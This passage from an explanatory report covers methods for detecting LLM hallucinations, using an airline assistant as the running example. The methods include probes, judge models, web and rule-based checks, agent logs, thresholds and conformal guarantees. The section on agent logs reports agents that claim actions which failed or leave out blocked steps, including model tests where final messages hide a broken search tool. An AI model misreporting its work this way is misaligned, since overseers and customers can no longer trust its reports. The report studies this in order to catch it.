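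Suppose the airline's assistant is wrong on 80% of refund questions and 10% of baggage questions, and the test has equal numbers of each. A probe that recognizes only the topic would have an AUROC of 0.85. It would not help the airline decide which refund answers to trust, and the airline would discover this only by calculating the AUROC for each topic separately.

Seo and colleagues propose subtracting the accuracy that a detector could achieve from the question alone:

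contribution of the model's own state ≈ total accuracy − accuracy from the question alone

They approximate the last term and conclude from this that existing methods rely heavily on such shortcuts. Their analysis covers predictions made before the model answers, and the question-only version of DRIFT also makes its predictions at that point.

Even a signal from the model itself may not indicate truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This association can lead the model to say, truly, that Obama studied there or, falsely, that he was born there, and its calculations look much the same in both cases.

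To test this, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as driven by an association. In Llama 3 8B, detectors had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.69 on association-driven errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on other errors.

Associations caused 1,406 of the model's 8,787 errors, or 16%. These errors were more common for well-known subjects. In the most popular group, 14% of all answers were errors of this kind and 34% were other errors, so about three in ten of the mistakes in that group would be hard to detect. The airline's assistant learned an outdated 48-hour cancellation rule in fine-tuning. That rule would probably look like recall too, and a probe would then miss it, just as a disagreement detector does.

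### New topics and tasks

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained early truth probes, which are classifiers that predict whether a statement is true. Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes did not carry over even to negated statements, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). A probe that labels "Paris is in France" as true may have learned only that the two names belong together, which would not help it classify "Paris is not in France".

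More recent probes often work on new questions if the task is similar. When Bhatnagar and colleagues trained DRIFT on one set of questions and tested it on another, most AUROC scores were between 0.72 and 0.88 using the question alone, and between 0.75 and 0.93 with the answer.

A change in the form of the answer can affect a probe's performance more than a change of subject. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers did almost as well on trivia as probes trained on trivia. But on long answers, probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long answers, no matter how many examples they were trained on. A team that needs to check long answers therefore can't avoid the expense of labeling them by training on trivia instead.

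Probe accuracy also depends on the kind of falsehood. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind it was trained for, and probes for five kinds of true and false statement also worked well on each other's statements. A probe trained on sycophancy, where the model tells users what they want to hear, did not work on those five kinds. A probe for one unusual form of lying scored about 0.28 on them, which means it usually ranked true statements as more suspect than false ones. A probe trained on every kind at once did well on all of them, which suggests that varied training data is the best protection. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* is more pessimistic about whether detectors work on data unlike their training data.

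### New models and fine-tuned models

A probe's weights define a direction in the model's activation space, and the probe gives a higher error score to answers whose activations lie further along it. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. If it rotates by an angle θ and nothing else changes, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the original separation, which is 87% at 30 degrees and zero at 90 degrees.

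Fine-tuning can also shift every activation by the same amount. If the shift adds 1 to w · h + b for all answers, their ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a score of 0.40 becomes 0.64. An airline with a threshold of 0.5 would start flagging answers it used to pass.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested the problem directly, although with safety probes, which detect things like harmful requests and personal data. Duan trained them on two models, changed the models and applied the old probes without refitting:

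| Change to the model | Probes whose AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Probes whose AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing the weights less precisely) | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

The effect varied with what the probe was built to detect. Across all the changes, personal-data probes showed a large drop in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes that separate dangerous requests from safe ones with similar wording. In a smaller check, probes that read the model's response, as most hallucination probes do, lost more than those that read the prompt (0.08 against 0.03).

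Tsatsos (2026) reported a more encouraging result in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Probes trained on four base models were applied, without retraining, to versions that developers had fine-tuned for chat or reasoning. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on the main test changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. This result conflicts with Duan's less than it seems to, because the main test used XSTest, the same set of prompts used for Duan's most stable probe.

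The probe failures Duan reported were mostly repairable. In a sample of cases, retraining the probe on the changed model typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, so fine-tuning had moved the information without erasing it. An easier repair needs no labels. The team runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. This fixed all 111 cases that needed repair.

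Refitting may not work as well for hallucinations. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, trained new probes after fine-tuning three models with LoRA and two similar methods. The table compares the AUROC before fine-tuning with the range afterwards:

| Questions | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 → 0.85–0.86 | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.86 → 0.87 |
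| NQ-Open | 0.75 → 0.71–0.74 | 0.77 → 0.72–0.73 | 0.76 → 0.73–0.75 |
| SQuAD | 0.71 → 0.72–0.78 | 0.78 → 0.75–0.76 | 0.74 → 0.74–0.75 |

All nine refitted probes on NQ-Open did worse than the originals. Since these probes were new, an outdated direction can't explain the drop. Detectors that compare repeated answers generally improved in the same experiments, so an airline that fine-tunes its model should compare both kinds of detector again.

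The evidence doesn't include an experiment that keeps a hallucination probe fixed while its model is fine-tuned, which would be closest to the airline's situation. Duan's results give good reason to expect the probe to lose accuracy, but they don't show how much. The airline can measure the loss by labeling a few hundred answers from the fine-tuned model and scoring them with both the old probe and a refitted one.

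Moving a probe to an unrelated model is harder because that model's activations may have a different length and their numbers may have different meanings. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this problem by running the same 300 or 600 reference examples through both models. They describe each new text by the angles between its activations and those of the reference examples, so a probe trained on one model's angles can be used on the other's. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their AUROC above the chance level of 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.90 would become 0.84 or higher. AUROC stayed at 0.99 for predicting the correct option on science questions but fell from 0.89 to 0.73 on TruthfulQA.

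An airline can also keep its old model and the probe fitted to it, and run the new model's answers through them to flag likely errors. This avoids refitting the probe, but the old model has to process every answer, and it won't have learned any facts the airline added later.

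## Judge models, external lookups and rule-based checks

A probe returns a score but no reason, so a reviewer who sees 0.91 still has to find the error. A judge model is a general language model prompted to assess another model's answer, and it can quote the sentence it flags and explain why. Other checks use evidence from a search engine, a database, a set of logical rules or the log of an agent's actions.

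### How a judge model reaches a verdict

In the simplest design, the judge model receives a prompt containing the question, the retrieved page and the answer, and judges whether the page supports the answer. *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, by Biswas and Vernier, describes a more elaborate design from Datadog, which sells monitoring software. It is the company's account of its own product, but it explains the engineering in useful detail.

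Datadog's judge fills in a rubric, which is a list of the points where the answer and the source disagree. Each entry contains a quote from both texts and a type. Suppose the airline's assistant tells a passenger to send proof of the death, says that the fare is available for 90 days after the flight, and adds a remark about time zones. The rubric might contain:

| Quote from the page | Quote from the answer | Type |
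|---|---|---|
| "must request the fare before departure" | "within 90 days after your flight" | Contradiction |
| None | "Toronto is three hours ahead" | Unsupported |
| "a death certificate or funeral notice" | "proof of the death" | Agreement |

The "agreement" type lets the judge cancel an objection if the two quotes it has written out turn out to match. Ordinary code then uses the types to determine whether to flag the answer. If a customer chooses to flag only contradictions, the code would flag the 90-day claim but not the time-zone remark.

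Biswas and Vernier require the quotes so that the judge stays close to the text, and Datadog's interface highlights them for the reviewer. A judge can misquote, so it helps to add a plain text search that checks whether each quote appears in the page or the answer.

The code can read the rubric only if it has a fixed format. Structured output enforces this by restricting the tokens the judge can write. At each step, the software sets the score of every token that doesn't fit the format to −∞, which makes its probability zero. Suppose the judge gives "partly" a probability of 0.5, "contradiction" 0.3 and "agreement" 0.2, but the format doesn't allow "partly". The probabilities of the other two then rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The judge will produce a valid type, although "partly" was originally more probable than either. Biswas and Vernier warn that such restrictions can reduce accuracy.

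Datadog therefore splits the work into two calls. In the first, the judge fills in the rubric as free text, with instructions to criticize its own reasoning and consider several interpretations. In the second, a smaller model copies the result into the required format. The prompt labels the source "expert advice" and the answer a "candidate answer" so that the judge treats the source as correct, which it would also do if the source were an outdated policy page.

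### How accurate judges are

Biswas and Vernier compared their design with a prompt from Patronus AI, another company that sells AI evaluation tools, and with Lynx, Patronus AI's own judge model. The last two columns of the table follow from their precision and recall on RAGTruth:

| Judge | F1, HaluBench | F1, RAGTruth | Errors caught per 100 flawed answers | False alarms per 100 flawed answers |
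|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Datadog's design | 0.844 | 0.810 | 83 | 22 |
| GPT-4o, Patronus AI's prompt | 0.862 | 0.777 | 68 | 7 |
| Lynx (8 billion parameters) | 0.836 | 0.733 | 86 | 49 |

With the same main model, Datadog's design caught 15 more flawed answers than the rival prompt and raised 15 more false alarms. The better choice depends on how much a missed error would harm the airline compared with an unnecessary review. Some of those false alarms may have been real errors, since later reviewers found many errors that RAGTruth's annotators had missed. The rival prompt did better on HaluBench, but Patronus AI built that benchmark, and a language model wrote its wrong answers by altering correct ones.

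LettuceDetect, the small token-level detector, reached an F1 of 0.79 on RAGTruth, close to Datadog's 0.81. However, it was trained on examples from RAGTruth, whereas a judge can be used on a new subject without labeled data.

Independent tests of judges give more modest results. In *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 was barely more accurate than a small specialized detector, and the general judge that Chen and colleagues tested did worse on long sources. Newer judges may do better, but their performance still depends heavily on their instructions, as Valjakka and colleagues found with GPT-5.4.

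### Shared errors and unstable verdicts

Asking a model to check its own answer can repeat the error. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers suing an airline submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, and it said yes.

A judge from another company is a better choice, but its errors are not independent of those of the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of leaderboard questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong choices among four options would match a third of the time. Models from the same provider tended to make more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even from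 different providers.

This is compatible with the more encouraging finding from Tan and colleagues that a second model seldom repeated the first one's consistent errors. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, while Tan's second model may have answered many of its questions correctly. Shared gaps in knowledge should also matter less when the judge is given the policy page, though two models can still misread the same sentence.

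A judge's verdict can also change between runs, like any language model's output. If a judge flags a borderline answer 60% of the time, two runs will disagree in 48% of cases (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Taking the majority of three runs barely helps, because it flags the answer 65% of the time. If the judge flags a clear error 95% of the time, a majority of three raises this to more than 99%. Voting corrects occasional errors but leaves borderline cases unstable. It is more useful to keep the vote as a score, such as three flags out of five, and send split votes to a person.

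### Searching for evidence

When the assistant answers without a source, or the source may be wrong, a checker can look for evidence itself. Suppose the assistant tells a passenger about the train from Vancouver's airport, the Canada Line, and adds that "it opened in 2011". The checker would work as follows:

1. Extract the claim from the answer.
2. Rewrite it so that it makes sense alone: "The Canada Line opened in 2011."
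3. Turn it into a search query and fetch the results.
4. Compare the claim with the results, which give the opening date as August 2009.
5. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or not found. This one is contradicted.

The second step is easy to overlook. Without that step, a search for "it opened in 2011" would return nothing useful, and a checker that matches "it" to the wrong thing may verify a different claim.

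This approach became popular with *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which split biographies into short claims and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT scored 58%. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google searches. Its system, SAFE, agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. SAFE cost $0.19 per response, compared with $4 for the annotators. At that price, checking 100,000 answers a month would cost $19,000.

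Time is a bigger obstacle than money for a live application. According to *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), systems that verify each claim separately can take more than 100 seconds per response. Once the search results have arrived, VeriFastScore uses a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters to extract and verify all the claims in one pass. It was 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, the system it imitates. At that rate, a 100-second check would take about 15 seconds. Its scores for individual responses had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's, but this measures how closely it copies VeriScore, including any mistakes, rather than how often its verdicts are true.

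A more capable model can still give unreliable verdicts. When Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web to label invented details, it found 81% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. They counted a detail as hallucinated if the search found nothing, which suits claims about famous people and published research better than claims about a small airline's refund rules.

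The airline should check answers about its own rules against the records it acts on, such as the system that calculates refunds. A web search might find the rule only in an old forum post, or not at all. Checking the airline's records can also catch mistakes that comparing the answer with the retrieved page would miss. If the refund system allows free cancellation for 24 hours, the assistant's answer of 48 hours is wrong even though the outdated policy page supports it.

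### Checks that need no learned model

Ordinary code can check claims that take certain forms. These checks are fast and return the same result every time, but each covers only a narrow kind of error.

**Citations.** Code can look up a court decision or paper in a database and compare the names, year and reference number. Checking the number alone is not enough. The invented *Varghese* decision, for example, had the volume and page of a real but unrelated case, *J.D. v. Azar*. Code can also search the full text for any quotation in the answer. A lawyer, or a judge model given the text of the decision, is still needed to check whether a real decision supports the argument for which the assistant cites it.

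Code can extract every number in the answer and look for it in the source, after converting variants such as "ninety" and "90" to one form. This check would flag the 90-day deadline, because 90 appears nowhere on the bereavement page. But if a policy page gives 24 hours for cancellations and 48 hours for reporting a damaged bag, the check will miss an answer that swaps them. It will also flag a correct refund of $340 that the assistant calculated from the fare, because that figure isn't in the source. Matching each number together with its unit and the words around it reduces the number of missed swaps, and recalculating the refund in code prevents the false alarm.

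**Software packages.** Coding assistants sometimes tell a programmer to install a package that doesn't exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models were invented. Looking up the name in the public registry catches these errors only until somebody registers it, and an attacker can publish malicious software under a name that models often invent. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions, so an attacker could easily find names to register. Checking names against a list of company-approved packages is safer.

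**Database fields.** If an assistant writes a database query, code can check each table and column in it against the schema, which lists the tables and columns that exist. This catches an invented column such as "refund_deadline". It doesn't catch a query that uses the purchase date when the rule depends on the travel date, since both columns exist.

### Checking answers against logical rules

Many of the airline's rules are conditions, which software can test exactly. AWS sells a service that does this, called Automated Reasoning checks. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, language models first translate the question and answer into values for a set of variables, and a logic program then applies the customer's rules to those values.

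The customer encodes the rules beforehand. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the syntax, which puts the operator first and uses "=>" for "if … then". A simplified version of the airline's bereavement policy needs two rules:

(=> eligible (and closeRelative requestedBeforeDeparture))

(=> (and closeRelative requestedBeforeDeparture) eligible)

Under the first rule, an eligible passenger must have lost a close relative and requested the fare before departure. Under the second, anyone who meets both conditions is eligible. For the passenger who has already flown home, the translation step should set "closeRelative" to true and "requestedBeforeDeparture" to false. The assistant's reply sets "eligible" to true, which breaks the first rule.

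The service returns one of several findings:

| Finding | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and the facts in the question prove the answer | A passenger whose father has died asks before flying, and the assistant offers the fare |
| Invalid | The answer contradicts them | A passenger first asks after flying, and the assistant offers the fare |
| Satisfiable | The answer could be true, but depends on something unstated | A passenger doesn't mention the date of travel, and the assistant offers the fare |
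| Impossible | The rules and facts conflict before the answer is considered | The policy contains both a 24-hour and a 48-hour limit for the same ticket |
| Translation ambiguous | The wording has no single clear translation | "I've flown out but not home yet" |

The "satisfiable" finding is especially useful to an assistant because the logic program can identify the missing condition, so the assistant can ask when the passenger is flying. An entailment classifier might only give that answer a middling score. AWS suggests feeding such findings back to the model so it can correct its answer.

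The proof is reliable only if the translation into logic is accurate. "Before departure" is ambiguous once a passenger has flown one leg of a return trip, and the policy's author may never have decided which departure it means. A rule such as "Staff may make exceptions in difficult circumstances" has no obvious true-or-false form, and leaving it out makes the encoded policy stricter than the real one. The logic program also can't check a claim that no variable covers, so the rules above can't expose the mistake if the assistant tells the passenger to fill in a form that doesn't exist.

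If a policy has overlapping variables, such as "purchaseDate" and "ticketDate", one translation may use the first and another the second. AWS's *Use Kiro CLI with an Automated Reasoning policy* warns that overlapping or unused variables can produce ambiguous results. Translation errors are also more likely when an answer depends on more variables.

The rules may also be wrong. AWS gives the example of a rule that consists only of "eligibleForParentalLeave". Its author may have meant to define a condition, but the rule makes everyone eligible. A similar mistake in the airline's rules would let the service "prove" that a passenger can get the bereavement fare after travel. Encoding the outdated 48-hour rule would likewise let it "prove" wrong answers about cancellation.

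A team can test the two steps separately. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* recommends testing the rules with generated scenarios and the translation with sample questions and answers. If a scenario lets someone claim the fare after travel, the rule needs fixing. If the rule is right but a sample answer gets the wrong finding, the variable descriptions probably need fixing. In June 2026 AWS added tools that partly automate these repairs. Its announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer defines the policy.

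AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This is a best case, and it doesn't show how many false responses the service accepts. If the figure means the share of correct responses that the service recognizes, a check that approved everything would score 100%. The airline would also need to test the service on false answers, worded the way its passengers and its assistant write.

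### Comparing an agent's report with its log

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by searching a database or changing a booking. When it finishes, it usually writes a report, which can contain false claims about what it did. Checking the report against a policy page would not reveal this kind of hallucination, but the software that runs the tools can record every call, and the report can be checked against that record.

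Suppose a passenger asks the airline's agent to cancel a $400 ticket, refund the money due and confirm by email. The log shows:

| Tool call | Result |
|---|---|
| Cancel the booking | Success |
| Refund $340 | Error: payment system unavailable |
| Send a confirmation email | Success |

If the agent reports that it has cancelled the ticket, refunded $340 and sent an email, a checker can match each claimed action to a call of the right type in the log, then compare the call's details and result with the claim. Here the refund claim fails because the refund call returned an error. It would also fail if the log contained no refund call.

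Suppose the agent reports only that it has cancelled the ticket and sent an email. Both claims are true, but the passenger will assume the refund is on its way. To catch this, the checker also has to look for failed calls, or parts of the request, that the report doesn't mention. The report can leave out some failures. For example, if the refund had gone through on a second attempt, the passenger would not need to hear about the first.

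OpenAI tests for this kind of omission with the "Broken Search Tool" test, described in the GPT-6 Astra system card. The model receives a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI measures how often the final message fails to acknowledge the missing tool. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions its products use to discourage this behavior, so users of those products should see fewer failures.

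OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two similar tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. An airline that upgrades its agent therefore can't assume that the agent's reports will become more complete.

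Comparing a report with a log is easiest when the agent has to list its actions in a fixed format, with a reference to the call behind each one. Matching free text to the log requires a judge model, which brings back the errors described above. The agent must also be unable to change the log. Even a complete log may contain little evidence about some claims. For example, it can show that the agent opened the refund policy, but not whether it applied the exclusion for basic fares. A successful call doesn't guarantee the intended effect either, so for refunds the checker should also query the payment system to see whether the money has moved.

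## How accurate detectors are and how to set the threshold

The share of a detector's flags that are right in a live application depends partly on how often the assistant is wrong and where the company sets the threshold, so a benchmark score alone can't predict it. Some benchmark labels are also wrong, and the test answers are often unlike the ones a live assistant gives.

### How many flags are right

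Suppose the airline's assistant gives 10,000 answers and 3% of them are wrong, which is about the error rate Do Rosario and colleagues found in commercial RAG products. A detector catches 80% of the wrong answers and flags 10% of the correct ones:

- Of the 300 wrong answers, it flags 240 and misses 60.
- Of the 9,700 correct answers, it flags 970.

Only 240 of the 1,210 flags are right, a precision of about 20%. Correct answers are so common that a tenth of them outnumbers all the errors. If r is the share of answers that are wrong, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, then

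precision = TPR × r ÷ (TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r))

| Answers that are wrong | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Missed errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 240 | 970 | 60 | 20% |
| 3% | 2% | 240 | 194 | 60 | 55% |
| 20% | 10% | 1,600 | 800 | 400 | 67% |

A company that tests a detector on a weak model and then upgrades the model will see precision fall, even if the detector works as well as before. A check with 20% precision can still be useful. The 8,790 answers it passes contain 60 errors, an error rate of 0.7% instead of 3%.

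The detector in this example is also better than most. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of errors at a 10% false positive rate requires an AUROC of about 0.93. At a 2% false positive rate, it requires about 0.98. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 catches 57% of errors at a 10% false positive rate and only 28% at 2%.

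A company with few reviewers can use only thresholds that raise few false alarms. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank BNY, therefore reports how many errors each method catches at false positive rates from 1% to 15%. The best method sometimes changed with the rate. Allowing a false positive rate of 15% instead of 5% caught many more errors on some datasets but hardly any more on a set of financial summaries.

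### The cost of each mistake

The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong, C_false the cost of flagging a correct answer and C_miss the cost of passing a wrong one. Then:

expected cost of flagging = (1 − p) × C_false

expected cost of passing = p × C_miss

Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a needless check by staff costs the airline $5, and a wrong refund promise costs $650, about the damages in the Moffatt case. The airline should flag a refund answer if its chance of being wrong is above 5/655, or 0.8%. Saying "Good evening" in the morning might do five cents' worth of harm, which gives a threshold of 5/5.05, or 99%, so the airline should in effect never flag greetings.

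These costs are averages, so if only one passenger in ten acts on a wrong refund promise, the average cost is $65 and the threshold rises to 7%.

With the $650 figure, the costs for 10,000 refund answers are as follows. The third row is the same detector at a lower threshold, where it catches 95% of errors but flags 30% of correct answers:

| Policy | False flags | Missed errors | Precision | Total cost |
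|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 300 | – | $195,000 |
| Detector, higher threshold | 970 | 60 | 20% | $43,850 |
| Detector, lower threshold | 2,910 | 15 | 9% | $24,300 |
| Staff check every answer | 9,700 | 0 | 3% | $48,500 |

The cheapest policy has a precision of only 9%. At the higher threshold, the detector saves little compared with checking everything by hand. The table assumes that staff recognize every error they see. It also leaves out the time they spend on wrong answers, but adding that time would not change the order of the policies.

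### Turning scores into probabilities

The cost rule needs a probability, but a detector's score often isn't one. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed error rate, so that about 30% of the answers that score 0.3 are wrong. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy had a higher AUROC on TriviaQA than a probe did (0.83 against 0.80), but it also had a higher calibration error (0.084 against 0.061).

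To calibrate a detector, a company labels a sample of its own assistant's answers as right or wrong and fits a curve that maps the detector's score to the share of answers that are wrong. It may need more than one curve. Singh and colleagues fitted separate curves for question answering, claim checking and everything else. They left RAGTruth out of the question-answering curve because its scores were distributed so differently from HaluEval's that combining the two made the results worse.

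Many detectors learn from equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so their scores are too high for an assistant that is rarely wrong. If r is again the live error rate, the correction is

live odds = odds from the score × r / (1 − r)

A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the answer is wrong. With 3% of live answers wrong, the corrected odds are 4 × 0.03 / 0.97 = 0.12, a probability of 11%, which is still far above the 0.8% threshold for refunds. The correction works only if live errors resemble the ones in training apart from being rarer.

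### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use it to delete doubtful claims from an answer. In their method, a higher score means a more trustworthy claim:

1. Collect n questions of the kind users ask, with the assistant's answers.
2. Split each answer into claims, score them and label them true or false.
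3. For each answer, record the score of its highest-scoring false claim. Any threshold at or above this removes all the false claims. An answer with none gets the lowest possible score.
4. Choose a tolerated failure rate α, sort the n recorded scores from low to high, and take number (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
5. In live answers, delete every claim that doesn't score above the threshold.

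With 99 answers and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If a new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Its score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold, in which case every claim left in the answer is true.

The guarantee holds for any model and any scoring method, though a poor scoring method leads to more deleted claims. In tests with GPT-4, the deletions raised the share of answers without a false claim from 30% to 80% on biographies and from 78% to 93% on search questions, and most claims remained. Stricter guarantees need more labeled answers, at least 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%.

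An answer counts as a success even when it has no claims left. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that strict targets often left answers empty or uninformative. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, found the same trade-off with GPT-6 Luna. Stricter targets came with better-supported answers, but also with fewer claims and more empty answers. Deleting claims can also make an answer misleading. If the airline's assistant writes that a bereavement fare exists and that passengers must request it before departure, removing the second claim leaves a true answer, but a passenger who relies on it could miss the deadline and lose money.

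The guarantee is an average over all questions. Suppose 80% of questions are about baggage and 20% are about refunds, and the filtered answers are error-free 98% of the time on baggage and 58% on refunds. The overall rate is 90%, which meets the guarantee. If a storm then raises the share of refund questions to 60%, the overall rate drops to 74%, even though the rate for each topic is unchanged.

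The guarantee fails here because the new questions no longer come from the same source as the labeled ones. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns that a change in either the inputs or the mix of correct labels breaks the guarantee. Yi Chen and colleagues found that it also failed for RAG answers, both when the questions shifted and when there was distracting material.

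The size of the drop varies widely. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney disease, not language models, a method with a 90% target was right for only 22 to 25% of patients in a new population. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) reports a milder effect for hallucination detection. Without the paper's adaptive method, the share of errors caught stayed roughly on target under different mixes of questions, but it varied more than with that method.

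Ordinary drift alarms are a poor guide to how far the guarantee falls short. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), they detected a change in all eight supply-chain tasks, but their readings had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the shortfall. The airline would do better to label a fresh sample after any large change in traffic and use it to recalculate the threshold. It could also set separate thresholds for refunds and baggage, which would have preserved the guarantee during the storm as long as the questions within each topic stayed similar.

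### What a small balanced test can show

*Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Bhatt, January 2026) describes a detector that combines several measurements inspired by neuroscience, including how much the source text changes the probability of the answer's tokens. Its reported AUROC was 0.87 on a small sample of 200 HaluBench examples, half of them hallucinated.

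The test is good evidence that the measurements are related to errors on this benchmark. Even an untrained version reached an AUROC of 0.80, and with 100 answers of each kind the 95% margin of error is only about 0.06. The margin for 0.87 is about 0.05, so the true figure could plausibly be from 0.82 to 0.92, a range that includes the scores of many competing methods. The trained versions' scores may be too high, because Bhatt lists 200 examples as their training data but describes no separate test set.

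We can't tell from the study how the detector would perform for the airline. At its best threshold, the untrained version caught 75% of errors and wrongly flagged 18% of correct answers. On the study's 200 examples, half of them wrong, that gives a precision of 81%, meaning 81% of flagged answers were actually wrong. At the same rates, 10,000 answers with 3% wrong would produce 225 true flags and 1,746 false ones, a precision of 11%. Since the false positive rate comes from only 100 correct answers, the number of false flags could plausibly be from 1,100 to 2,600. Bhatt also picked the threshold that worked best on these examples, so a new set would probably give worse results.

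The paper compares its AUROC of 0.87 with the 87.4% accuracy of the judge model Lynx, but AUROC and accuracy are different measures. Bhatt's best version had an accuracy of 81.5%, on a much smaller set of examples.

A random sample of live answers avoids the distortion of an artificially balanced test set, but it contains few errors. If the airline labels 1,000 answers and 30 are wrong, a detector that catches 24 of them has a measured detection rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 63% and 90%. The false positive rate is much more certain because it is measured on the 970 correct answers.

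### Wrong labels and planted answers

Many published tests label an answer correct or wrong by comparing its words with a reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, and researchers often count an answer as wrong if it scores below 0.3. A correct answer in a long sentence can score below 0.3 because most of its words are not in the short reference answer.

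Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, had three people check 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE-L and a judge model disagreed. Of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as hallucinated, people agreed on only 40%, compared with 74% for the judge. Janiak and colleagues then scored six detectors again with the judge's labels. These are the results for Mistral 7B's answers to search questions:

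| Detector | AUROC, ROUGE-L labels | AUROC, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| EigenScore (variation in activations between answers) | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The paper reports the largest drop as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score of 0.85, the drop is 31%. The drops were smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, and some of its scores rose. Both models are small by current standards, and all three datasets consist of short factual questions.

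Longer answers were more often wrong. For Mistral, the average length of ten answers gave a mean AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy. A company testing a detector should include length as a baseline, since a method that needs more compute may be measuring little besides length.

Poor labels can also make a good detector look useless. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested four detectors on two 3-billion-parameter models. On TruthfulQA, where software labeled answers by word overlap, every detector had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.59. The labels put the models' accuracy at about 60%, twice what such models usually achieve. On TriviaQA, the same detectors scored between 0.69 and 0.89. Even those scores are doubtful, because the labels counted only 5 to 12 of each model's 200 answers as correct. By Bhatnagar and colleagues' labels, a 7-billion-parameter model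 answered 57% of similar questions correctly, so the software may have rejected many correct answers.

Using a judge model for the labels reduces these problems but doesn't remove them, especially when errors are rare. Suppose 300 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and the judge marks all of them as wrong, along with 5% of the correct ones. Of the 785 answers it marks as wrong, 485 are correct. Measured against these labels, a perfect detector would seem to catch only 38% of the errors.

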